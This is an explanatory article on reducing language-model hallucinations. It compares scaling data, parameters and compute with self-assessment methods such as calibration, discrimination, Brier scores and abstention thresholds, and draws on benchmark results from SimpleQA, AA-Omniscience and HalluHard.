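# Scaling data and compute versus self-assessment as remedies for AI unreliability

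## Confident errors and the two proposed remedies

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text that continues the text they are given. Some of their statements are false, and the false ones often sound as confident as the true ones. These confident errors are usually called hallucinations. Researchers pursue two remedies. One is to train and run the models with more data and computation, so that they are wrong less often. The other is to improve their self-assessment, meaning a model's estimate of whether its answer is right and what it does with that estimate. A model with good self-assessment would decline to answer, express doubt or check its work when it was likely to be wrong.

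A 2025 comparison separates the two unusually well. OpenAI tested two of its smaller models, o4-mini and its successor GPT-5-mini (also called gpt-5-thinking-mini), without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the rates of right and wrong answers, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) adds the rates of abstention, meaning no specific answer. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%.

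The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) than GPT-5-mini, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. On the 4,326 questions in the set, the models differ by fewer than 90 right answers and more than 2,100 wrong ones. When GPT-5-mini gave an answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Its abstentions may also explain part of its small deficit in accuracy. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini becomes the more accurate of the two when each question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions.

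SimpleQA is hard by design, so o4-mini's 75% error rate on it is a poor guide to how often the model errs in everyday use. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains that human trainers wrote the questions and kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. A typical question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A second trainer had to reach the same answer independently. Wei and colleagues still estimate that about 3% of the items are faulty, but that is far too few to explain a gap of 49 percentage points.

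### How a language model comes to answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and training adjusts its numbers, called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. According to OpenAI, the text and later training material for the GPT-5 models came from the public internet, other organisations, users and paid trainers.

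Pretraining text is fluent language with no labels marking sentences as true or false, and the model has to approximate its whole distribution. Spelling and grammar follow regular patterns, so errors there disappear as models grow, but arbitrary facts that the text rarely mentions have no pattern to learn. OpenAI compares this to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays. No algorithm, however advanced, could learn to tell the date from the picture. A pretrained model that lacks someone's date of birth will still complete "was born on" with a date, because a date normally follows those words.

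Developers then post-train the pretrained model on instructions, human preferences or graded tasks, which shapes how it answers, including whether it ever replies "I don't know". Post-training removes some falsehoods, such as popular misconceptions, but leaves others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, in July, June and January, but the birthday is in autumn. They argue that such errors persist partly because most tests of language models give credit for a lucky guess and none for an honest abstention.

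Many recent models, including o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, also reason before they answer, writing out a long chain of intermediate steps that the user may never see. OpenAI trains this behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Reasoning fixes some errors completely. In ten trials run by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Models receive the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides the individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and arrived at 1. Reasoning helps much less with a birthday that the model never learned, because the model has nothing to work it out from.

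### Errors, confident errors and flagged errors

One example in the SimpleQA paper is a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A model that replies "Virgil van Dijk" makes a confident error. If it replies "possibly Virgil van Dijk, but I am not sure", it makes the same factual mistake but warns the reader that it may be wrong, and if it replies "I don't know", it makes no factual mistake.

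Benchmarks often don't distinguish between the two kinds of wrong reply. Wei and colleagues instruct their grader to mark an answer incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even when the answer hedges. The 75% and 26% above therefore include both kinds, although OpenAI treats the error rate as the rate of hallucination. This probably makes little difference for terse answers to short questions, but it would matter more in a long reply, where a writer can express doubt about one date and state everything else flatly.

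In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) base their proposal on the distinction between a hallucination, which they define as a confident error, and a properly hedged error, which they regard as a hypothesis offered to the reader. The hedge has to vary with the answer, because if a model attaches "I may be wrong" to everything, readers can't use the hedge to decide which statements to check.

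### What each remedy includes

"More data and compute" is shorthand for several things that developers can increase separately:

- the number of parameters, which gives the model more room to store facts and patterns;
- the training text, which determines what facts it can meet and how often;
- the computation spent on training;
- test-time compute, the computation spent while answering, either on longer reasoning or on several attempts at once. OpenAI sells a setting of its larger GPT-5 reasoning model that works in parallel in this way.

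The first three mainly add to what a model has stored. Test-time compute adds no facts by itself, but it lets a model derive an answer or catch a mistake, as in the letter-counting case.

Self-assessment also takes several forms. The most direct is stating a confidence level. Wei and colleagues asked models for their best guess and the percentage chance that it was correct. When its confidence is low, a model can decline to guess or hedge its wording. A model can also recheck itself. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple procedure in which the model answers a question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers agree and abstains if they do not. All four leading models they tried gave fewer wrong answers with this procedure, but each also gave fewer right ones.

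Finally, a model can ask for help. The same researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. They answered with a polynomial gradient method, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme, all wrong. A careful human assistant would have asked where the letters came from. A model with access to a search engine can also look the answer up, and its estimate of its own knowledge helps it decide whether a search is worthwhile.

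### Two factors behind every count of wrong answers

A piece of arithmetic shows where each remedy acts:

**wrong answers = questions the model cannot answer correctly × the share of those it answers anyway**

More data and compute mainly reduce the number of questions that a model cannot answer, while self-assessment mainly reduces the share of those questions that it answers anyway. The table gives both measures for three pairs of models on SimpleQA. The figures for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini come from OpenAI, and the rest come from Wei and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from the others. All numbers are percentages.

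| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Not answered correctly | Share of those answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76 | 99 |
| GPT-5-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 78 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 91.4 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 61.8 | 98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 94.9 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 76.5 | 48 |

Nearly all of the change between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini is in the last column. GPT-4o, by contrast, answered far more questions correctly than the smaller GPT-4o-mini and still attempted almost all the others, so greater knowledge alone cut wrong answers by a third. Of Anthropic's two Claude models, Opus is larger and knew much more than Haiku, yet it gave nearly twice as many wrong answers because it also attempted many more of the questions it could not get right. More knowledge reduces wrong answers only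 if the model does not also become more willing to guess. These commercial models differ in more than size, so the comparisons illustrate the arithmetic but cannot isolate what caused each change.

The word "cannot" is imprecise because a test records only what a model did, and a model sometimes abstains when its answer would have been right. GPT-5-mini's 78% must include such questions if, as Kalai and colleagues found, the model overtakes o4-mini once it is told the scoring rule. A model that abstains more therefore also tends to look less knowledgeable, so the two factors are not fully independent in practice. Hedging reduces the number of confident wrong answers but not the total number of wrong answers, so for confident errors the last column should count only wrong answers given without a sign of doubt.

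Some tests report the second factor directly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) put 6,000 difficult questions from 42 professional and academic topics to models and told them to answer only when confident. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. This rate is easily misread as the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so about 22% of its responses were wrong. GPT-5 at high reasoning had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so roughly 49% of its responses were wrong.

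Newer models know much more, but greater knowledge still doesn't guarantee fewer errors. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision of its own test, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 46, so about 22% of its answers are wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply about 59% right answers and 5% wrong ones, less than a quarter of Fable's error rate.

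The two remedies overlap. The reasoning model o1-mini answered about as many SimpleQA questions correctly as GPT-4o-mini (8.1% against 8.6%), but it abstained on 28.5% of questions, compared with under 1% for GPT-4o-mini. *Introducing SimpleQA*, published by OpenAI, suggests that o1-mini may have used its reasoning to recognise when it lacked the answer. If so, test-time compute can improve self-assessment as well as accuracy. Self-assessment can also require more compute, as the double-answer check described above does on every question.

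### Who stresses which remedy

Yona and colleagues argue that models without search have improved on factual questions mostly by storing more facts, with much less progress in distinguishing facts they have stored from facts they have not. Competition on accuracy encourages developers to keep adding knowledge. When xAI's Grok 4 led the first AA-Omniscience ranking for accuracy, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that more parameters and more pretraining compute might be the reason. It also noted that Anthropic's models had reached the top of the combined ranking through a low hallucination rate.

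Yona and colleagues emphasize self-assessment, particularly wording that reflects how uncertain the model is. Kalai and colleagues also emphasize self-assessment. They want the main benchmarks to stop rewarding guesses, and they expect some questions to remain unanswerable however much models grow or search. Neither group asks developers to stop adding knowledge. Yona and colleagues call the two efforts complementary and concede that only more knowledge will help when a model is wrong and has no internal sign of doubt. Most researchers want both, and SimpleQA's designers include both in their description of an ideal model, which would answer as many questions correctly as possible and not attempt those it was not confident about.

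## Calibration, discrimination and abstention

Self-assessment can reduce wrong answers only if a model's confidence carries information about which answers are wrong. Researchers measure this in several ways, and a model can score perfectly on one measure and very badly on another. For example, two hypothetical models might each answer the same 100 questions, get 60 right, and attach a confidence to every answer, whether stated in words or derived from the model's internal probabilities.

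- Model A says 60% every time.
- Model B says 90% on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right.

A and B are equally accurate, and neither is overconfident. But a reader with time to check 50 answers would know which of B's answers to check, and would have to pick at random among A's.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as a conditional probability:

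**P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1**

Of all the answers that a calibrated model gives at 80%, then, 80% are right. A and B both meet this definition exactly.

Real confidences take many different values, with few answers at each, so researchers sort answers into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the share of answers in it:

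**ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|**

A and B both have an ECE of zero. If A claimed 80% every time, its ECE would be 0.20.

A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one on the same pictures. The smaller network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The larger network was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

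Binning is a weakness of ECE because opposite errors in the same bin cancel. Suppose a model gives 91% confidence to 100 answers that are all right, and 99% confidence to another 100, of which 90 are right. In a bin that runs from 90% to 100%, average confidence and average accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero. Yet the model's confidence is 9 points too low for the first group and 9 points too high for the second, and it is more confident in the less accurate group. Results can also depend on the number of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted one summer's daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different plots with 9, 10 and 11 bins. They recommend an algorithm that sets the bins automatically by fitting the best curve that never falls as confidence rises.

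Better bins would not help with model A, though. Anyone who knows a model's average accuracy can bring its ECE to zero by using that average as the confidence for every answer, without learning anything about the individual answers.

### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one of the model's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random. AUROC is the chance that the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

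**AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(both have the same confidence)**

The 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones form 2,400 such pairs. For model A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. For model B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, and 750 pairs are ties, so its AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.81. This is realistic, since Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found most AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85.

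AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving B's confidences to 45% and 15% would leave its AUROC at 0.81 but make it badly calibrated. A model can therefore have either calibration or discrimination without the other, and A has only calibration.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, responds to both properties. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared distance between confidence and outcome:

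**Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²**

Lower is better. Model A scores 0.24 and model B 0.15.

The score is strictly proper, which means that only an honest report gives the best expected result. If a model assigns its answer a probability b of being right but reports r, its expected penalty is b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r², which rearranges to (r − b)² + b(1 − b). The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when r equals b. For example, a model that assigns 60% but reports 90% has an expected penalty of 0.33, compared with 0.24 if it reports 60%.

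The same algebra splits the score into parts. Put all answers with the same confidence p into one group, and let w be the group's share of all answers, q the share of the group that is right, and a the overall accuracy. The average penalty inside a group is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaging over the groups, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does step by step, gives the decomposition that Murphy published in 1973:

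**Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − a)² + a(1 − a)**

The first term measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures discrimination by how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, and a larger value lowers the score. The third is the score of a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence. The three terms are 0, 0 and 0.24 for A, and 0, 0.09 and 0.24 for B.

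Developers can often repair miscalibration after training. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) reports an experiment with five kinds of classifier on a dataset with 14 labels. The experiment used Platt scaling, which passes a model's raw scores through an S-shaped curve fitted to examples with known answers. This lowered a neural network's miscalibration term on 13 of the 14 labels. Ensembles of decision trees generally had higher resolution than a simpler statistical model. Platt scaling with a rising curve changes the scores but keeps their order, so it cannot make a model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

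The Brier score has two drawbacks for comparing language models. The first is that it mixes self-assessment with knowledge, because the last term shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A model that is right on 80% of questions and always states 80% confidence scores 0.16, almost the same as B, despite having no discrimination. The second is that a language model supplies the answers as well as the confidences. Kalai and colleagues imagine a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence, which gives it a calibration error and a Brier score of zero. They also imagine a model that is always right but always states 0% confidence, which has the worst possible calibration error. Neither ECE nor the Brier score can therefore replace a count of right and wrong answers.

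### When to abstain

A model that knows its chance of being right still needs a rule for when to answer. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost L points, and an abstention earn 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns on average

**p × 1 − (1 − p) × L**

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means p(1 + L) > L, or

**p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)**

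The threshold t is the probability of being correct above which a model should answer rather than abstain. If errors carry no penalty, as on tests scored on accuracy alone, t is 0 and the model should always guess. If an error loses as many points as a right answer gains, as in the net score of AA-Omniscience, t is 50%. A penalty three times the reward raises t to 75%, and a penalty nine times the reward raises it to 90%.

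C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems, which could pass doubtful cases to a person. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) describes a version in which the system rejects a case if the probability of its most likely label falls below a threshold. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test can create the same incentive without penalties by giving one point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and t points for an abstention. If t is 0.75, guessing scores more on average than abstaining only when the guess has more than a 75% chance of being right.

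No value of L suits every use. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. For users who cannot put a number on the harm of an error, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, consider two alternatives. A user can cap the error rate among answered questions and ask for as many answers as possible, or fix the share of questions to answer and ask for the fewest errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek prove that the best strategy in all these cases is to answer when the expected loss is below a cut-off and abstain when it is above, with only the cut-off differing between cases.

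Franc and colleagues also show that any score that ranks the cases correctly is enough to build this strategy, though the cut-off must then come from data. The rule also doesn't require precise probabilities away from the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 88% or above 96%. Calibration across the whole range is valuable mainly because it lets one model serve users with different values of L, who can each apply a threshold directly to the stated confidence.

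A single threshold can go wrong even for a model that is calibrated overall. Suppose that when a model reports 80% confidence, it is right 90% of the time in geography and 70% of the time in law, with equally many questions in each. It is right 80% of the time across the two subjects, so it counts as calibrated. With a threshold t of 75%, it should answer the geography questions and abstain on the law questions, but it will answer both. Fumera and colleagues proved that separate thresholds for each category do at least as well as a single one when the probabilities contain errors. In their experiment on classifying farmland in remote-sensing images, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at the same rejection rate. However, they tuned the thresholds on the same images they used for testing, which favours the rule with more thresholds, so the size of the gain is doubtful.

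### What abstention costs

Suppose each error deducts 3 points. Model B should then answer the 50 questions on which its confidence is 90% and abstain on the others. Its errors fall from 40 to 5. It also loses 15 right answers, a quarter of its total, because its confidence does not separate them from the 35 wrong ones in the same group. Its score rises from 60 − 120 = −60 to 45 − 15 = 30.

Model A has no such option. Its 60% is below the 75% threshold, so under the rule it abstains on everything and scores 0. It could abstain at random, but every 100 abstentions would remove 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so the answers it did give would still be wrong 40% of the time. Cutting its errors to 5 would mean dropping seven out of eight questions and keeping only 7 or 8 of its 60 right answers.

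A risk-coverage curve shows this trade at every threshold. Coverage is the share of questions a model attempts, and selective risk is the share of those attempts that are wrong. As the threshold falls, coverage rises towards 100% and the risk moves towards the model's ordinary error rate. A's curve is flat at 40%, while B's stays at 10% up to 50% coverage and then climbs to 40%. Even a model that ranked its answers perfectly would make errors at high enough coverage. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) gives the example of a classifier with an error rate of 29%. With perfect ranking, its risk would be zero up to 71% coverage, and every answer added after that would be wrong.

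The area under this curve, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage. It is about 0.40 for A and 0.19 for B. The lowest possible AURC for a model with 60 right answers is 0.10, which requires a perfect ranking. Some researchers subtract this minimum so that the result reflects the ranking and not the number of errors.

The curve also shows differences that AUROC hides. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) warns that models with equal AUROCs can differ in how many errors they make at high confidence. Two more invented models, each with 60 right answers out of 100, show how large the difference can be:

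- One is most confident in 48 right answers, less confident in its 40 wrong ones, and least confident in its other 12 right ones.
- The other is most confident in 8 wrong answers, less confident in all 60 right ones, and least confident in its other 32 wrong ones.

Both models have an AUROC of exactly 0.80. If each answers only the 48 questions it is most confident about, the model that ranks right answers highest makes no errors, and the model that ranks wrong answers highest makes 8. If each answers 68% of the questions, the first makes 20 errors and the second makes 8. A hospital that wanted very few errors would choose the first model and a trivia app that wanted many answers would choose the second, but AUROC alone would not help either of them choose.

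Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with weaker discrimination than B's, with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. This result is central to their case against relying on abstention alone.

### More knowledge against better self-assessment

The same scoring rule can compare the two remedies. Take a larger model C, also invented, that answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right. Model B answers only the 50 questions on which it is confident. Their scores are:

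- **B: 45 − 5L**
- **C: 80 − 20L**

The two scores are equal when 35 = 15L, which gives L = 7/3, or about 2.3. The larger model, C, scores higher when the penalty for an error is below that value, and the self-assessing model, B, scores higher when it is above. C leads by 60 to 40 at a penalty of 1, and B leads by 30 to 20 at a penalty of 3. Above a penalty of 4, C's score is negative, so it would score higher by abstaining on every question. B's score stays positive until the penalty reaches 9.

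B can also change its policy as L changes. When L is below 3/7, B's threshold is under 30%, so it should answer every question, which gives it a score of 60 − 40L. That score never exceeds C's, because C has more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

The numbers are arbitrary, and a different B or C would move the crossing point, but there will be a crossing whenever one model has more right answers and the other has fewer wrong ones. On SimpleQA, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores 22 − 26L. The scores are equal at L = 0.04, so GPT-5-mini is the better model unless errors do almost no harm. The choice is closer on AA-Omniscience v1.1, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores about 68 − 22L and Gemini 4 Carbon about 59 − 5L, which puts the crossing near L = 0.5. Fable is the better choice for someone who thinks an error does a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good,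 and Gemini is better for someone who thinks the harm and good are equal.

A model could also have both advantages. It could get 80 questions right, like C, but assign 90% confidence to 80 questions, of which it gets 72 right, and 40% to the other 20, of which it gets 8 right. If it answers only the 80 confident ones, it scores 72 − 8L, which is more than B for every L below 9 and more than C for every L above 2/3. Below 2/3, it should answer everything, as C does.

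### Hard cases

**An overconfident model can still rank its answers perfectly.** Suppose a model assigns 100% confidence to the 60 questions it gets right and 90% to the 40 it gets wrong. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is 0.36 and its Brier score is 0.32, worse than A's. Under a criterion in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its miscalibration. This model fails because its resolution is 0.24 and its miscalibration is 0.32. If an error loses 3 points and the model applies the 75% threshold to its own confidence, it answers every question and scores −60.

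Yet it is far more useful than A, because once someone finds the right cut-off, such as 95%, they can remove every error and keep every right answer. Guo and colleagues describe a simple method called histogram binning, which tests the model on questions with known answers and replaces each stated confidence with the share of answers at that level that were right. Here 100% would stay at 100% and 90% would become 0%. The method assumes that later questions resemble the test questions. It could not help A, because A gives every answer the same confidence.

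A model that abstains on every question makes no errors, so its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience would be 0%. Its selective risk is undefined, because it is zero errors divided by zero attempts, and there are no answers on which to test its calibration or discrimination. Its overall accuracy is zero, so Yona and colleagues recommend tracking overall accuracy alongside accuracy on attempted questions. Its score is also zero, whatever the penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rule in each question. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four models had negative scores, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough.

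The definitions easily cover questions whose answers no model can find, such as a private person's unrecorded birthday. A guess at the date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under the rule a model should abstain if the penalty for an error is more than 1/364 of a point.

Other questions have no true answer, such as one that asks in which year Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. Any year given in reply has zero probability of being right. But "he lost it" is a correct statement, and a test should mark it as right rather than as an abstention. The same wording can count as an abstention on one test and as a correct answer on another. Kalai and colleagues mention a benchmark for social bias that describes two people of different religions running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The story gives no evidence either way, so "I don't know" is the correct answer.

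The question "When did the Battle of Panipat take place?" is ambiguous because there were three such battles, in 1526, 1556 and 1761. A model may reliably recall all three dates, but if the person is equally likely to mean any of the battles, a single date has only a one in three chance of being the one they want. This low probability reflects doubt about what the question means, so more knowledge of Indian history would not raise it. A threshold rule would have the model abstain if the penalty for an error is more than half a point, although it could instead give all three dates or ask which battle the person means. A clarifying question does not fit naturally into a scheme that scores every reply as right, wrong or abstaining. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this scheme is deliberately simple, and Yona and colleagues leave genuinely ambiguous questions out of their analysis.

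## What more data and parameters do to factual errors

A language model can recall a fact only if its training text stated the fact and training stored it in the parameters in a usable form. Developers can make the first more likely by adding text and the second more likely by adding parameters. Both help a great deal with common facts but much less with rare ones, and neither helps with a question that no text answers.

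### How repetition affects recall

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect of repetition by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Accuracy also rose with model size, and on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, this model was over four times as accurate as a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters.

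The counts are rough. When the researchers read 300 of the documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Questions about rare facts might also be harder, so the researchers checked for that in two ways. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents but barely changed on those that had few to lose, because the model had already done badly on them. Repetition therefore seems to cause at least part of the difference in accuracy.

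On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and concluded that matching human accuracy would take more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. Their introduction gives the figure as 10<sup>15</sup>. An extrapolation this long can't establish an exact number, but both estimates are far beyond BLOOM's size.

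More text of the same kind would probably help little. Across five independently gathered collections of web text and encyclopedia articles, largely the same trivia facts were common and the same ones were rare (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97), so another large scrape of the web would mostly repeat facts that are already common. Giving the model three paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia worked much better, especially for rare facts.

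### How much a model can store

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) directly measured how much information models store by training them from scratch on generated biographies of invented people. They calculated how many bits of information each model must hold to reproduce the biographies as accurately as it did. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so picking out one of the 67,200 birth dates in their data takes about 16 bits.

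When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their design. At that rate, a birth date takes up about eight parameters, not counting the person's name, and a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. When each fact appeared only 100 times, storage fell to 1 bit per parameter.

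If a model of modest size has room for an encyclopedia, lack of space is probably not the main reason that BLOOM missed so much trivia. In real training text, many facts appear far fewer than 100 times and are surrounded by material of little value. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by mixing one part useful text with seven parts junk. The models' capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20 when facts appeared 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 when they appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web page carries its site's name, reduced the loss at 100 repetitions from a factor of 20 to 2. Better selection and labelling of text can thus add knowledge without adding parameters, at least in small models trained on artificial facts.

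A newer study, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), tested models in actual use with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some questions were about the founding year of an institution, and others were about a computer scientist's field and one real piece of their work. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy again rose linearly with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Each further gain of the same amount therefore requires multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor.

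Li also tested whether newer models of a given size recall more than older ones. Among 100 models with known release dates, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On general benchmarks, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. Li's explanation is that better methods can fit skills such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but a fact such as a founding year can't be worked out from other facts, so it has to take up space in the parameters.

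Li's method of filtering questions weakens the result on model size. Li dropped a question if a more capable reference model got it wrong and a less capable one got it right. This favours questions on which accuracy rises with capability, so it builds part of the relationship into the test. The flat trend over time is less exposed to this problem. Only right answers earn credit, so the test does not show whether a model that lacks a fact guesses or abstains.

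### Larger models in longer conversations

Short trivia questions are an artificial use of a chatbot. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations about specialised subjects. Its 950 opening questions covered legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines (250 each) and programming (200). After each reply, another language model wrote a follow-up question, so every conversation had three turns. The tested models were instructed to cite a source for every factual claim.

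An automated judge then looked up the sources, reading full texts where it could. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the cited source did not exist, did not match its description, or did not fully support the claim. A true statement with the wrong citation therefore counts as a hallucination, so the rates are higher than the share of false statements. For programming, the judge counted a whole reply as a hallucination if it contained any invented package, function or installation command.

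The table gives the percentage of claims (or, for programming, of replies) that the judge marked as hallucinations. The last column averages the four subjects.

| Model | Programming | Medical | Research | Legal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 71.0 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 63.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50.3 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 52.8 | 71.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5 | 95.7 | 92.9 | 67.1 | 79.5 |
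| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.2 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 51.8 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 44.8 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 33.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 32.2 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 33.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 15.8 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 35.6 | 38.2 |

The average rate falls at every step up in both model families, but the change varies by subject. From Haiku to Opus, the rate in programming fell by more than half, while the rates for research and medicine fell by only about 10 points and stayed above 80%. Between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, the medical rate did not fall. Half the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and supporting a claim often requires a detail that appears only in the full text of a source. Fan and colleagues suggest that function names and paper titles recur across the web but such details do not, which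 fits what Kandpal and colleagues found about repetition.

Size may not explain all of the fall. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts, and models in the same family differ in training and settings. GPT-5's training text runs to September 2024, while the two smaller versions' ends in May 2024. Opus's training text also ends later than Haiku's. These cutoff dates probably matter little for the research and medical questions, which rest on documents published by 2023. The smaller GPT-5 versions ran with minimal reasoning, and GPT-5 ran with none. A developer can also change the choice of training text or the post-training between sizes, and an outsider can't separate those effects from the effect of parameters.

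Web search, by contrast, can be compared on and off in the same model. It cut Opus's average in half, from 60.0% to 30.2%, a larger drop than the one from Haiku to Opus. It reduced invented or mismatched references in the research questions from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%. Claims that the cited source did not support also fell, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Fan and colleagues note that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. Search made no clear difference for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal questions or for Opus on programming, where the rates rose by 2 to 3 points, which could be chance.

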